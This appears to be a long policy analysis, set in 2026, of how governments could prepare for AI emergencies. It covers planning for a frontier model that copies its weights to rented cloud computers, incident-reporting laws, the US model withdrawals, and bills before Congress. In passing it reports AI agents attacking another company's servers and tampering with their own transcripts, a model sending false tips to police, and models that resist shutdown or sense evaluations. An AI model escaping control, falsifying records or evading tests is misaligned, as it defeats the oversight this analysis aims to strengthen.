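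| Capability | Cyberattack on hospitals (S = 1) | AI-designed virus (S = 2) | Escaped model on rented computers (S = 2) | Self-improving AI beyond control (S = 3) | No-regret score | Insurance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis coordination team | 2, 1, no | 2, 1, no | 2, 1, no | 2, 1, no | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency compute shutdown | 2, 3, no | – | 3, 2, yes | 3, 3, yes | 1 | 2 |
| Disease surveillance | – | 3, 1, yes | – | – | 1 | 1 |

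A government using the no-regret rule would start with the coordination team, which helps a little in all four scenarios. Under the insurance rule, it would start with the shutdown capability and leave the coordination team until last, because officials could improvise a substitute for the team. Neither rule requires estimating how likely each scenario is.

Both rules have weaknesses. The no-regret score leaves out the cost of building a capability and treats "significant" harm as acceptable, so a government could still regret building a capability that scores well. The insurance score leaves out side effects, so the power to switch off a whole country's electricity could score well.

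### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. They say they consider the resulting ranking tentative, but two patterns are worth testing on a larger scale.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led almost every ranking, which suggests that governments could begin there before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a ranking rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32 percent, the highest share.

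Coordination may also have scored well partly because the category is so broad. Almost any emergency requires institutions to mobilise, but few require cutting off a particular kind of infrastructure. If the team had split coordination into narrower tasks, such as calling a cloud company or briefing allies, each might have scored lower.

In loss-of-control scenarios, the gap between what the response required and what a competent government could improvise was 62 percent, compared with 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since health services and cybersecurity agencies already exist, while no country has a service for recapturing AI systems. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at the same time, so a government that had built 11 of them might be little better off than one that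 had built none.

That last conclusion depends heavily on the yes-or-no rating for "necessary". Real responses can partly succeed, and slowing an escaped system for a week could help a lot even if nobody could stop it. The raters also had to assume that the capabilities needed later in the response were already in place, which makes each one look more useful than it might be in practice.

If the method leaves out likelihood, a far-fetched scenario counts as much as a plausible one, so whoever chooses the scenario library largely determines the result. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended giving likelihood less weight rather than ignoring it. A sensible compromise would be to compute the priorities with equal weights, then check whether they change when officials weight the scenarios using several different forecasts.

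The pilot also measures only the capabilities governments would need, and nobody has published a comparable audit of the ones they have. Britain comes closest with its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of 23 response capabilities that a separate team challenged for the first time in 2026. But that review tests the country against the worst cases in its planning assumptions, so it will provide little information about readiness for AI emergencies unless someone adds them to those assumptions.

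### A frontier model on rented computers

Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies its weights out of its developer's systems and starts running on rented cloud computers. Officials can work out what they would have to do without knowing how likely this is.

Somebody would first have to notice the copy, and the developer, the cloud company or a victim could easily miss it because its account might look like any other paying customer's. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) found that detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking and no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommended that governments track compute, consider compulsory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. A common vocabulary would also help. The Institute for Security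 and Technology has proposed seven indicators, including scheming and deception, with a five-level scale that both engineers and executives could use.

The company would then have to tell the government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An escaped model that has not yet hurt anyone might not meet that condition. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency in which software can copy itself within minutes.

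Next, one agency would have to take charge. Britain gives each type of emergency to the department that handles the subject day to day. An escaped model could belong to the technology department, the cybersecurity agency or the police, and they could spend the first day arguing over who leads. According to the UK Government (2025), central plans now set out the roles of the Cabinet Office and the lead department for each catastrophic risk. Since AI counts as a chronic risk, it may not have such a plan. Governments could name a lead agency for each type of AI crisis at almost no cost.

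The lead agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company identify the customer, preserve the evidence and suspend the account. Many companies would probably cooperate after a phone call. The power matters when a company doubts what the government tells it, fears that a wrongly disconnected customer will sue, or has its computers abroad. Governments with little compute at home would depend on foreign authorities to act. Britain is reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its legal framework for emergencies. The review is a good opportunity to settle who could order such a suspension and how a customer could challenge it.

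Suspending one account might leave copies of the AI elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containment, which stops the AI from operating and spreading, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before officials lift the restrictions. If they reconnect everything while a dormant copy survives, the emergency can start again. The paper also distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from an AI that works against its operators. Automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading suit accidents, but an adversary that adapts calls for deliberate escalation by people with the authority to order it.

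The harm done by emergency measures rises steeply with delay. Closing an account on the first day would inconvenience almost nobody. For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power supplies, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment and might still fail to stop the AI. Michael Vermeer of RAND concluded in November 2025 that existing technical tools were unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option he considered, a specialised AI that hunts down copies of the rogue one, is speculative and could itself get out of control. Governments should therefore spend most of their effort on the first few hours, when less disruptive measures can still work.

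Backup power, spare medicines and ways of working without the internet would make a large shutdown less deadly, and so easier for a leader to order. They would also help in ordinary disasters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents of all sizes to become a normal part of life, and argues that countries able to absorb them could overtake rivals that adopted AI first. If he is right, resilience would be worth building even if no AI ever escaped. His argument is strongest for moderate accidents, though, because these preparations would not protect a country against an AI that had permanently taken control.

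American researchers have made similar arguments. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency, including loss of control. They drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials routinely prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. In November 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still urging the government to make policymakers more aware of the risks and able to respond quickly. RAND asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports limited optimism about the measures' feasibility. The experts answered more than a year before the incidents of July 2026, which may have changed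 what is politically possible.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A government can use capability-based planning to decide what to have ready, and if-then commitments to decide when to use it. These commitments became common among AI companies after Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. A year later, the analyst Holden Karnofsky set out the general idea and argued that people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on such a commitment.

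The companies' record is mixed. In May 2024, 20 of them promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Eight of the 20 had not published a framework by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Companies also set quite different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

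Anthropic's reasoning is a good argument for putting such commitments into law. A company that stops by itself may lose customers to a less careful rival. A law that applies to all companies would prevent competition within a country from undoing the commitment, though it would not remove the pressure between countries.

Governments also need commitments of their own. A company's threshold commits the company to strengthening its security, but it does not determine which official responds. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A simple one could be confirmation from a developer or cloud company that a frontier model is running outside its developer's control. The lead agency would then take charge within an hour, and cloud companies would suspend the accounts involved. Because some alarms will be false, ministers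 would automatically review the decision the next day.

Thresholds work only for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure. A government could respond perfectly to a copied model and still miss a slow shift of decisions from people to machines, because that shift never crosses a threshold. The list of thresholds therefore needs regular revision so that it doesn't become outdated like the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, which kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

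### China's emergency system

China already includes AI in its general system for disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need widespread monitoring and prevention. Two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for warning signs, rescuing people and limiting the damage, and rebuilding.

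In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The committee sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asked providers to monitor their systems continuously. Chinese officials now have an agreed scale for classifying AI incidents, which British and American officials largely lack.

China's system is less complete than it looks. The guidelines are not binding, and most of the country's AI rules deal with forbidden content, discrimination and ordinary security failures. A survey of 13 Chinese developers found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. China already registers models before public release, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding two conditions to registration. A developer would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks and maintain a policy stating what it would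 do as its models became more dangerous.

This would be easier to introduce than a new agency, and a regulator could refuse registration to companies that did not comply. But registration comes just before release, too late to prevent an accident during internal testing like the one at OpenAI in July. It also helps mainly with the first two phases. For the third, the proposal relies on compute providers to cut off a rogue system and on developers to restrict access to dangerous models. Only a realistic drill could show whether they could do so quickly enough.

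### The people who would carry out the plan

The pilot's ratings assume a generally competent government, but actual governments vary widely. Britain's crisis management programme has trained more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior officials, according to the Cabinet Office. Those trained should know how to run a meeting under pressure and record a decision. But the programme teaches general crisis management, so the figure does not show how many officials could read a cloud company's records and recognise a copied model.

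Crisis-game players and the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 both said that second kind of skill was scarce. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A basic desk with one expert each in AI models, cloud computing and emergency law would therefore need about 15. Most rich countries could afford that, although they would have to compete with AI companies' salaries for some of the staff.

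Governments can bring in outside experts during an emergency if they arrange it early. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments check which working relationships they already have with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 rather than beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suggest vetting outside specialists in advance. Some should come from universities or independent testing organisations, so that the government does not rely only on the companies involved.

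Officials' growing use of AI in their own work creates another weakness. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate other software by itself, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Central regulators soon responded by restricting its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, but the episode shows how quickly a tool can enter public offices before anyone has decided whether to trust it.

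An emergency could also leave officials without the tools they rely on. If a ministry used the model that had escaped, it would have to stop using that model when its workload was highest or act on advice it no longer trusted. To prepare, the ministry could keep a second model from a different developer and practise doing its most urgent tasks without either one. Banning AI from government would also avoid the problem, but officials would then have to work at human speed against much faster software.

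## The record of 2025 and 2026: what governments have done about frontier AI

At the start of 2025, governments mostly relied on AI companies to keep their safety promises. By the end of 2026, the United States had forced a company to withdraw two models, California had passed several laws on frontier AI, and the European Union could inspect models and fine their developers. The fastest of these actions depended on powers that legislators had created for other purposes, or on requests that companies could in theory refuse. Laws written for frontier AI give governments a firmer basis for action, but they take much longer to produce, and most still apply mainly to released models.

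### The June order and the withdrawn models

President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical version in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for companies. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had set 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last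 month*, 2026).

The test covers only hacking. It would probably still catch a model that could automate AI research, because a model that good at programming would also be a skilled hacker, but it might miss one that helped people make biological weapons. Companies can also use a model internally for months before the 30 days begin.

Trump's order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, notes that the order invokes no statute and argues that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without statutory authority.

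Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). American export law lets the department skip the public consultation that most regulations require when it restricts technology with military uses, and largely shields those decisions from ordinary court review. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

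Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that, until late June, the big question was whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Then OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted users. OpenAI objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

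Think tanks that disagree about most regulation agreed that the framework was not voluntary in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called it voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as involuntary pre-approval.

The June system gave companies less certainty than ordinary licensing, in which an applicant normally knows what standard it has to meet and how to appeal if it fails. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and the worst version of a licensing regime. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but did not publish it. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms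 and beyond* (2026), more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release it.

Some secrecy is justified. If officials published the hacking test, developers could train their models to do badly on it, and attackers would learn what the government considers dangerous. Officials could avoid both problems and still publish the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and what a company can do about a refusal.

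The withdrawal showed that the US government can remove a model from the market very quickly if an American company runs the model on computers the company controls. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have achieved little. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the 19-day withdrawal made anyone safer, because the standard for getting a model back is secret. The drawbacks are easier to see. RANE warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, and a foreign business that lost Fable overnight has a reason to consider a supplier whose models the US government cannot withdraw.

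### Promises and requests

The administration next turned to written promises, and on 29 September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

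The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the task force has now agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

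The pledges set a first deadline three months after signature, which is fast by the standards of regulation. But they are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little access, and still keep its pledge.

In early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had already told the government about the weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks,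 but it did not announce a pause.

The companies could decline because this was only a request. An order forbidding publication would have faced the strong constitutional presumption against prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. An order to stop the research would have needed a statute authorizing it, and no American law was written to address such research.

The NSA also has divided interests, since a weakness that endangers American communications may help it read foreign ones. In this case, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the agency publicly called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards, a step that protects everyone. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country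 or a few companies. Her essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), makes a good case for deciding in advance whom a company tells first, how long it keeps the details private, and who warns hospitals and banks.

Part of that procedure may exist. The June order told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse would need a broader remit to handle a weakness in a cryptographic method, which can affect thousands of programs at once.

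### What the state laws leave out

While the White House improvised its AI policy, states passed laws that it opposed. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against differing state laws, which *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

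Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus in American states and abroad around such frameworks. The frameworks let outsiders compare what companies promise, though a framework can be vague and still comply.

The definitions matter more than the deadlines because they determine what the laws cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that under both laws a catastrophic risk must involve death, injury or damage from a single incident. This leaves out a gradual loss of control, in which no single event is large enough to count. The state definitions of a "critical safety incident" mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls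 or monitoring.

It is unclear whether the law would require a report of an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which might count as deceiving the developer. In a similar case, the company's lawyers would be the first to decide whether a report was required. A clearer rule would require one whenever a model gets out of a test environment, regardless of its motive or whether anyone is harmed.

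Internal deployment is the larger gap. California's law partly covers it by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law does not specify what a company should measure, so the company need not report what share of its research AI is doing. At Anthropic that share rose steeply within five months, a period in which a company would file only one or two quarterly summaries.

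California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently signed two more laws. LaCasse reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 1 January 2028, and that AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Neither law requires developers to build a "kill switch" for their models, as the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have. If the six companies keep their promise to the White House, their auditors will have been working for two years before California has its registry.

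### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has stronger legal powers than either state. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, enough to matter even to a frontier developer.

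By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI was running an internal test, mostly with a model it never planned to sell, so the exemption seems to apply. But the agents reached other companies' real servers, so the Commission could argue that this was no longer laboratory research. OpenAI could answer that it never intended a real-world test.

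The exemption looks weaker for Anthropic, because some of its website incidents happened during everyday work and the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police was already being sold.

Legislators sensibly created the exemption so that university laboratories would not need a regulator's approval for every experiment and companies could test models for faults. But the exemption is based on the assumption that a model in a laboratory affects nobody outside it. If the lawyers are right, Europe can remove a finished product from sale but has little authority over a model before release, when agents have most often escaped. Its strongest sanction, barring a model from Europe, is also indirect because it does not stop an American company from using the model in California.

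### Britain and China

Britain has the reverse problem. Its AI Security Institute can examine models before release, but Britain still has no binding rules for the most powerful models. The institute therefore depends on companies' consent, and a worrying result does not automatically lead to any action. Its results are still useful to everyone. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), for example, it reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

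Learning to test models before legislating is still a sensible way to begin. A government that has spent three years doing so can write a better law than one without that experience. British ministers have not yet moved on to legislation.

China requires registration before public release, while its 2025 emergency guidelines are non-binding. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until the ministry issues a final list, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

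The American action in June did almost the opposite, cutting foreigners off from a service that ran on American computers. Both governments used trade law, which is fast and familiar to officials. But trade law controls who receives a technology, so a company could still build a dangerous system at home without exporting anything.

### The bills before Congress

A federal statute could cover what companies do internally and give the informal licensing system a legal basis. Congress has produced many proposals but has not passed one. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were then negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, prompted largely by the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that the race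 to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act shows how fast the politics of frontier AI moved. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The original version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

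The table compares the revised act with its main rivals. Hashim and colleagues compare the first three but give a start date only for the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal and status | Regulator | Trigger | Power to block | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan; revised bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent testers | Evaluation of advanced models, without binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | – |
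| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff; bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent testers | Release of an advanced model | No release without approval | – |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft) | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with government evaluators inside companies | Internal or external deployment | Commerce secretary can block release; regulator can limit growth in capabilities | Emergency halts almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
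| Sanders–Casar proposal (announced in September) | New federal body | Any development of "advanced" AI | Pause until the new body sets rules; permanent ban on superintelligence | – |

The SAFE AI Act best addresses the incidents of 2026. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have needed an evaluation. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to releases, so it would not have covered that model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

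The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Existing computer crime law punishes people who deliberately break into systems, and the June order tells prosecutors to prioritize those who use AI to do it. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Civil liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent such accidents, and no prosecutor would have to prove intent.

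The most ambitious clause would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. CAISI would first have to decide how to measure that growth. The simplest measure, pretraining loss, misses much of the recent improvement in capabilities.

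The act's timetable is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, so the rules could arrive just as the process they are supposed to limit accelerates. Some delay is unavoidable, because American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and answer comments before the rule becomes binding. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the act passed, but would have little independent information about when to do so until the evaluators arrived. Congress could fix much of this by writing requirements for incident reports and evaluators' access into the statute itself, to take effect within weeks.

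A deadline will not help much if the regulator is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a similar plan and concluded that a requirement to pass a test before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. It also questioned the need to build a private testing industry from scratch. With roughly five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones.

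The Sanders–Casar proposal avoids the problem of pacing by stopping development first, but its definition of banned AI would be hard to enforce. According to Common Dreams, it would ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. A developer could always say it did not expect its system to resist, and a regulator might be unable to show otherwise until the system resisted. The temporary pause would be easier to enforce than the ban, provided the law defined "advanced" AI by something officials can measure.

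None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump can veto any bill they pass, and only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer.

### Amodei's aviation model

Blocking unsafe models also has support from the industry. In his June essay, Amodei proposed aviation-style regulation under which models would have to pass tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI.

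Amodei acknowledges two standard objections, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic decisions well and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The second is also a reason to be able to reverse a release, since tests before launch will miss some faults. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft because they know where it is, but nobody can track every copy of a model's published weights.

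The analogy also fails before release. Unlike a prototype aircraft, which can hurt few people while it stays in its hangar, a prototype model can break into another company's systems from inside the laboratory or help design its own successor. Aviation-style certification would therefore have to begin at internal deployment.

Legislators should also compare what companies recommend in essays with the bills they circulate. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei publicly called for laws to slow frontier development. The draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought could pass,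 but a weak law could still discourage Congress from writing a better one.

### How governments could abuse these powers

A company that needs official approval before it can sell its main product will find it hard to refuse officials' other requests. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could use pre-release vetting to extract concessions. Early concessions might serve the public, but later ones might restrict what AI models can say. China's government can already block AI products from its citizens and restrict what those products tell them.

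Anthropic's experience illustrates the worry. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Anthropic was still contesting the designation in two federal courts in April, when it revealed that a new model was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. Two months later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models.

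This sequence does not prove retaliation, since the models' hacking abilities were a real reason for concern and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. But Anthropic lost products that customers were already using, while OpenAI only narrowed a launch. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could have acted the same way, and because the criteria were secret, nobody could have shown the difference. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a broader pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Under such a system, a company may benefit as much from good relations with the White House as from good safety work.

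Governments can also be too lenient with a company they depend on, because officials who rely on a model every day will be reluctant to declare it unsafe. In May the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The greater danger is that AI could make a government less dependent on its own people. Anyone who tries to seize power illegally today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police, programmers and clerks, many of whom can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce how much of this cooperation a leader needs. They also point out that checks between branches of government work only while no branch can think and act vastly more effectively than the others. A president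 with exclusive access to a superintelligence might be able to get round a court or legislature without openly defying it.

Early access already creates a small version of this problem, because for up to 30 days the government could have a powerful hacking tool that most of its targets do not yet know how to defend against. The June order mentions restrictions on use but leaves them to an unpublished framework.

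None of this makes it safer to leave the powers with companies. Their executives are unelected, and the companies will have any superintelligence before a government does. The objection also applies more strongly to the present system than to the bills, because a statute can at least set conditions on official power, whereas the Commerce Department withdrew two models without meeting any published test.

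### Safeguards

The letter LaCasse describes asked the government to publish how it reviews models, which is the simplest safeguard. A statute could go further and require the same test for every developer above a stated threshold. Officials who wanted to target one company would then have to show that it had failed a test its rivals had passed.

Emergency orders should expire unless someone renews them. For example, a law could let the commerce secretary halt a model for 14 days and require a judge to approve any extension after reviewing the evidence, in secret if necessary. The secretary could still act as quickly as in June, but an unjustified order would end within two weeks instead of lasting until the government chose to lift it.

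It also helps if the people who run the tests are not the ones who make the decision. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would use independent testers, so a president could not easily order a bad result. But private testers may be too close to the companies. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, avoid that problem but are not independent of the administration. Congress could reduce the administration's influence by giving the head of the testing office a fixed term and requiring that a copy of each result go to a bipartisan committee.

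Legislators can also investigate both companies and the executive. The Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a subcommittee investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions about it. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which would let it demand the unpublished framework as well as company records. LaCasse notes that Democrats on existing committees may resist losing jurisdiction to it.

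The main provisions of these bills don't cover the government's own use of AI, so limits on that use need separate legislation. Anthropic tried to set such limits by contract, but a contract protects people only while the government buys from Anthropic, and the military now has other suppliers. A law could apply the same limits to every supplier by requiring a named official to approve each use of force and each search of citizens' data. It could also require agencies to keep a record, open to inspectors and courts, of the instructions officials give to AI systems. If a leader used AI to replace clerks who might have refused an illegal order, the record would at least preserve evidence of the order.

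## Strategic analysis: whether to race, deter, hedge, delay or prohibit

The laws and orders of 2026 mostly govern domestic companies. A government also needs a policy towards rival states that might build superintelligence first. It could race them, threaten to sabotage any rival that pulls too far ahead, keep several options open, agree with its rivals on a delay, or seek a worldwide prohibition. People who favour different strategies mostly disagree about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, how likely its builder is to lose control of it, and how far the United States and China could trust each other's promises.

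### Racing to be first

The case for racing depends on the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In November 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A government that took this advice would spend heavily on data centres and power stations, restrict chip exports and guard its companies' model weights like military secrets.

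IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the first group to automate AI research might turn a small lead into a large one, interfere with its rivals' projects and develop new weapons. If progress ran at ten times today's speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

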